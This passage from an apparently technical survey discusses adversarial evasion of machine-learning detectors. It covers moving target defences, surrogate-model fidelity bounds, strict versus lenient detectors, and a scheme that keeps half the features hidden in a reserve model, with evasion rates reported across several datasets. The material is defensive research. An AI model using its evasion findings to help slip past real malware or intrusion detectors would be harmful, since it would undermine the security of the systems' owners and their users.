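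Accuracy also limits how much replacing a model can lower a surrogate's fidelity on ordinary inputs. Two models can disagree on an input only if at least one of them is wrong about it, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. The digit classifier that Amich and colleagues started from was 99.72% accurate. An equally accurate replacement disagrees with it on at most 0.56% of ordinary digits, so a surrogate with 98% fidelity to the first still has at least 97.4% fidelity to the second. Their classifier of small photographs was 83.63% accurate, so an equally accurate replacement could disagree with it on up to 33% of inputs.

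The bound doesn't cover inputs that an attacker has altered, which are the inputs on which Amich and colleagues wanted the variants to differ. Rashid and Such tested whether several moving target defences had this effect for malware on Android and Windows. They found that attackers could evade these defences at high rates, even with surrogates trained on the detectors' answers to 100 programs or fewer. Attackers could also recognise that they faced a moving target and, in some cases, work out important settings.

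Some of these defences may give a different answer each time someone sends the same program. Others keep their answers fixed until an event such as the thousandth query. Sethi and colleagues tested a simple defence of the first kind, in which 50 models vote and the system accepts an input with a probability equal to the share of votes for accepting it. The evasion rate of an attacker who trusted every answer fell by 22.9% on average. An attacker who repeated each probe five times regained most of the loss, for the same reason that voting worked against the spiking networks. The attacker wants inputs that most of the models classify as legitimate, and those inputs get a consistent answer.

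The most recent of these experiments used disguised internet traffic. *NETGUISE* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) reports that 43.5% of evasion attempts still succeeded after four rounds of retraining both the classifier and the evader.

### Keeping half of the features in reserve

Retraining requires the owner to be able to tell the attacks from legitimate inputs afterwards. Sethi and colleagues point out that a strict detector can make this impossible.

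In the paper's example, a detector looks at two features, each 0 or 1. Legitimate inputs are (1, 1) and malicious ones are (0, 0). A lenient detector accepts anything with at least one 1. An attacker who knows only this rule might send (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If the attacks are (1, 0), the owner can retrain the detector to check the second feature, and if they are (0, 1), to check the first. The owner can't retrain it to block (1, 1) attacks, because they are identical to legitimate inputs. A strict detector that accepts only (1, 1) is harder to evade, but every attack that gets through is identical to legitimate data.

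The contrast grows with the number of features, N. A strict detector that requires all N features to be one accepts one random input in 2^N, while a detector that checks a single feature accepts half. With ten features, the strict detector accepts one in 1,024. But an attacker who gets past it knows exactly what legitimate data look like, whereas an attacker who gets past the single-feature detector still has 512 possibilities to choose from.

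Sethi and colleagues' conclusion that strict detectors are a bad choice for a long contest seems too sweeping. In their test on artificial data with ten features, the strict detector let through 4% of attacks and an ordinary one let through 99%. Many owners would accept a harder clean-up afterwards for such a large reduction in successful attacks. Their argument is much stronger for mouse movements, where the strict detector let through 88% and the ordinary one 99%.

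They propose deliberately leaving some useful features out of the detector. Probing can't show that a feature matters if the deployed model ignores it. The owner trains a second model on the hidden features and keeps it in reserve. This lets the owner notice the first attack and recover from it, but doesn't prevent it.

They tried this on five datasets. The deployed detector used a random half of the features. The simulated attacker probed it, then sent attack samples chosen to look as legitimate as possible.

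| Dataset | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, half hidden | Evasion of the deployed model | Evasion of the reserve model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 100% | 100% | 99% | 67% |
| Mouse movements | 100% | 100% | 99% | 65% |
| Phishing pages | 93.1% | 89.4% | 99% | 47% |
| Digits, 0 or 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 99% | 32% |
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 99% | 32% |

The attacker evaded the deployed model almost every time, and would have done the same if that model had used all the features. But the reserve model stopped between a third and two thirds of the same attack samples. The attacker had found values that worked for the visible features but had no reason to choose particular values for the hidden ones.

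Hidden features also make an attack easier to notice before anyone has labelled the new inputs. Sethi and colleagues trained 50 models on different random halves of the features and counted the successful attack samples that split the vote, with between a quarter and three quarters of the models on each side. An average of 12% of the samples split the vote when the deployed detector used every feature, and 39% did when half the features were hidden. On the mouse movements, however, the share rose only from 0.2% to 7.5%, so the owner of that detector would still have little evidence of an attack.

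Under Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Sethi and colleagues maintain that their proposal follows this principle, because the attacker may know every feature and only each feature's importance is kept secret. The random choice of hidden features can also be seen as a key, which the owner could change if it leaked.

Accuracy fell by up to 4.6 percentage points for as long as the features stayed hidden, whether or not anyone attacked. The error rate rose from 2.9% to 4.9% on the first digit dataset and from 0.5% to 5.1%, a tenfold increase, on the second.

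The experiment also favours the defender because the attacker had no real data. An attacker with a few hundred legitimate programs can imitate them in every feature, including those the detector seems to ignore. The hidden half would then offer much less protection.

When the owner switches to the reserve model, the attacker's old answers are far less useful than they were after the limit moved from 0.60 to 0.65, because the new model uses different features. The attacker has to start near the beginning of a new learning curve. At 100 probes a day, with the knee of the curve at 1,500 probes, this would give the owner about two weeks, after which there is no second reserve. Dividing the features into four groups instead of two would allow three such switches, but each model would have only a quarter of the features.
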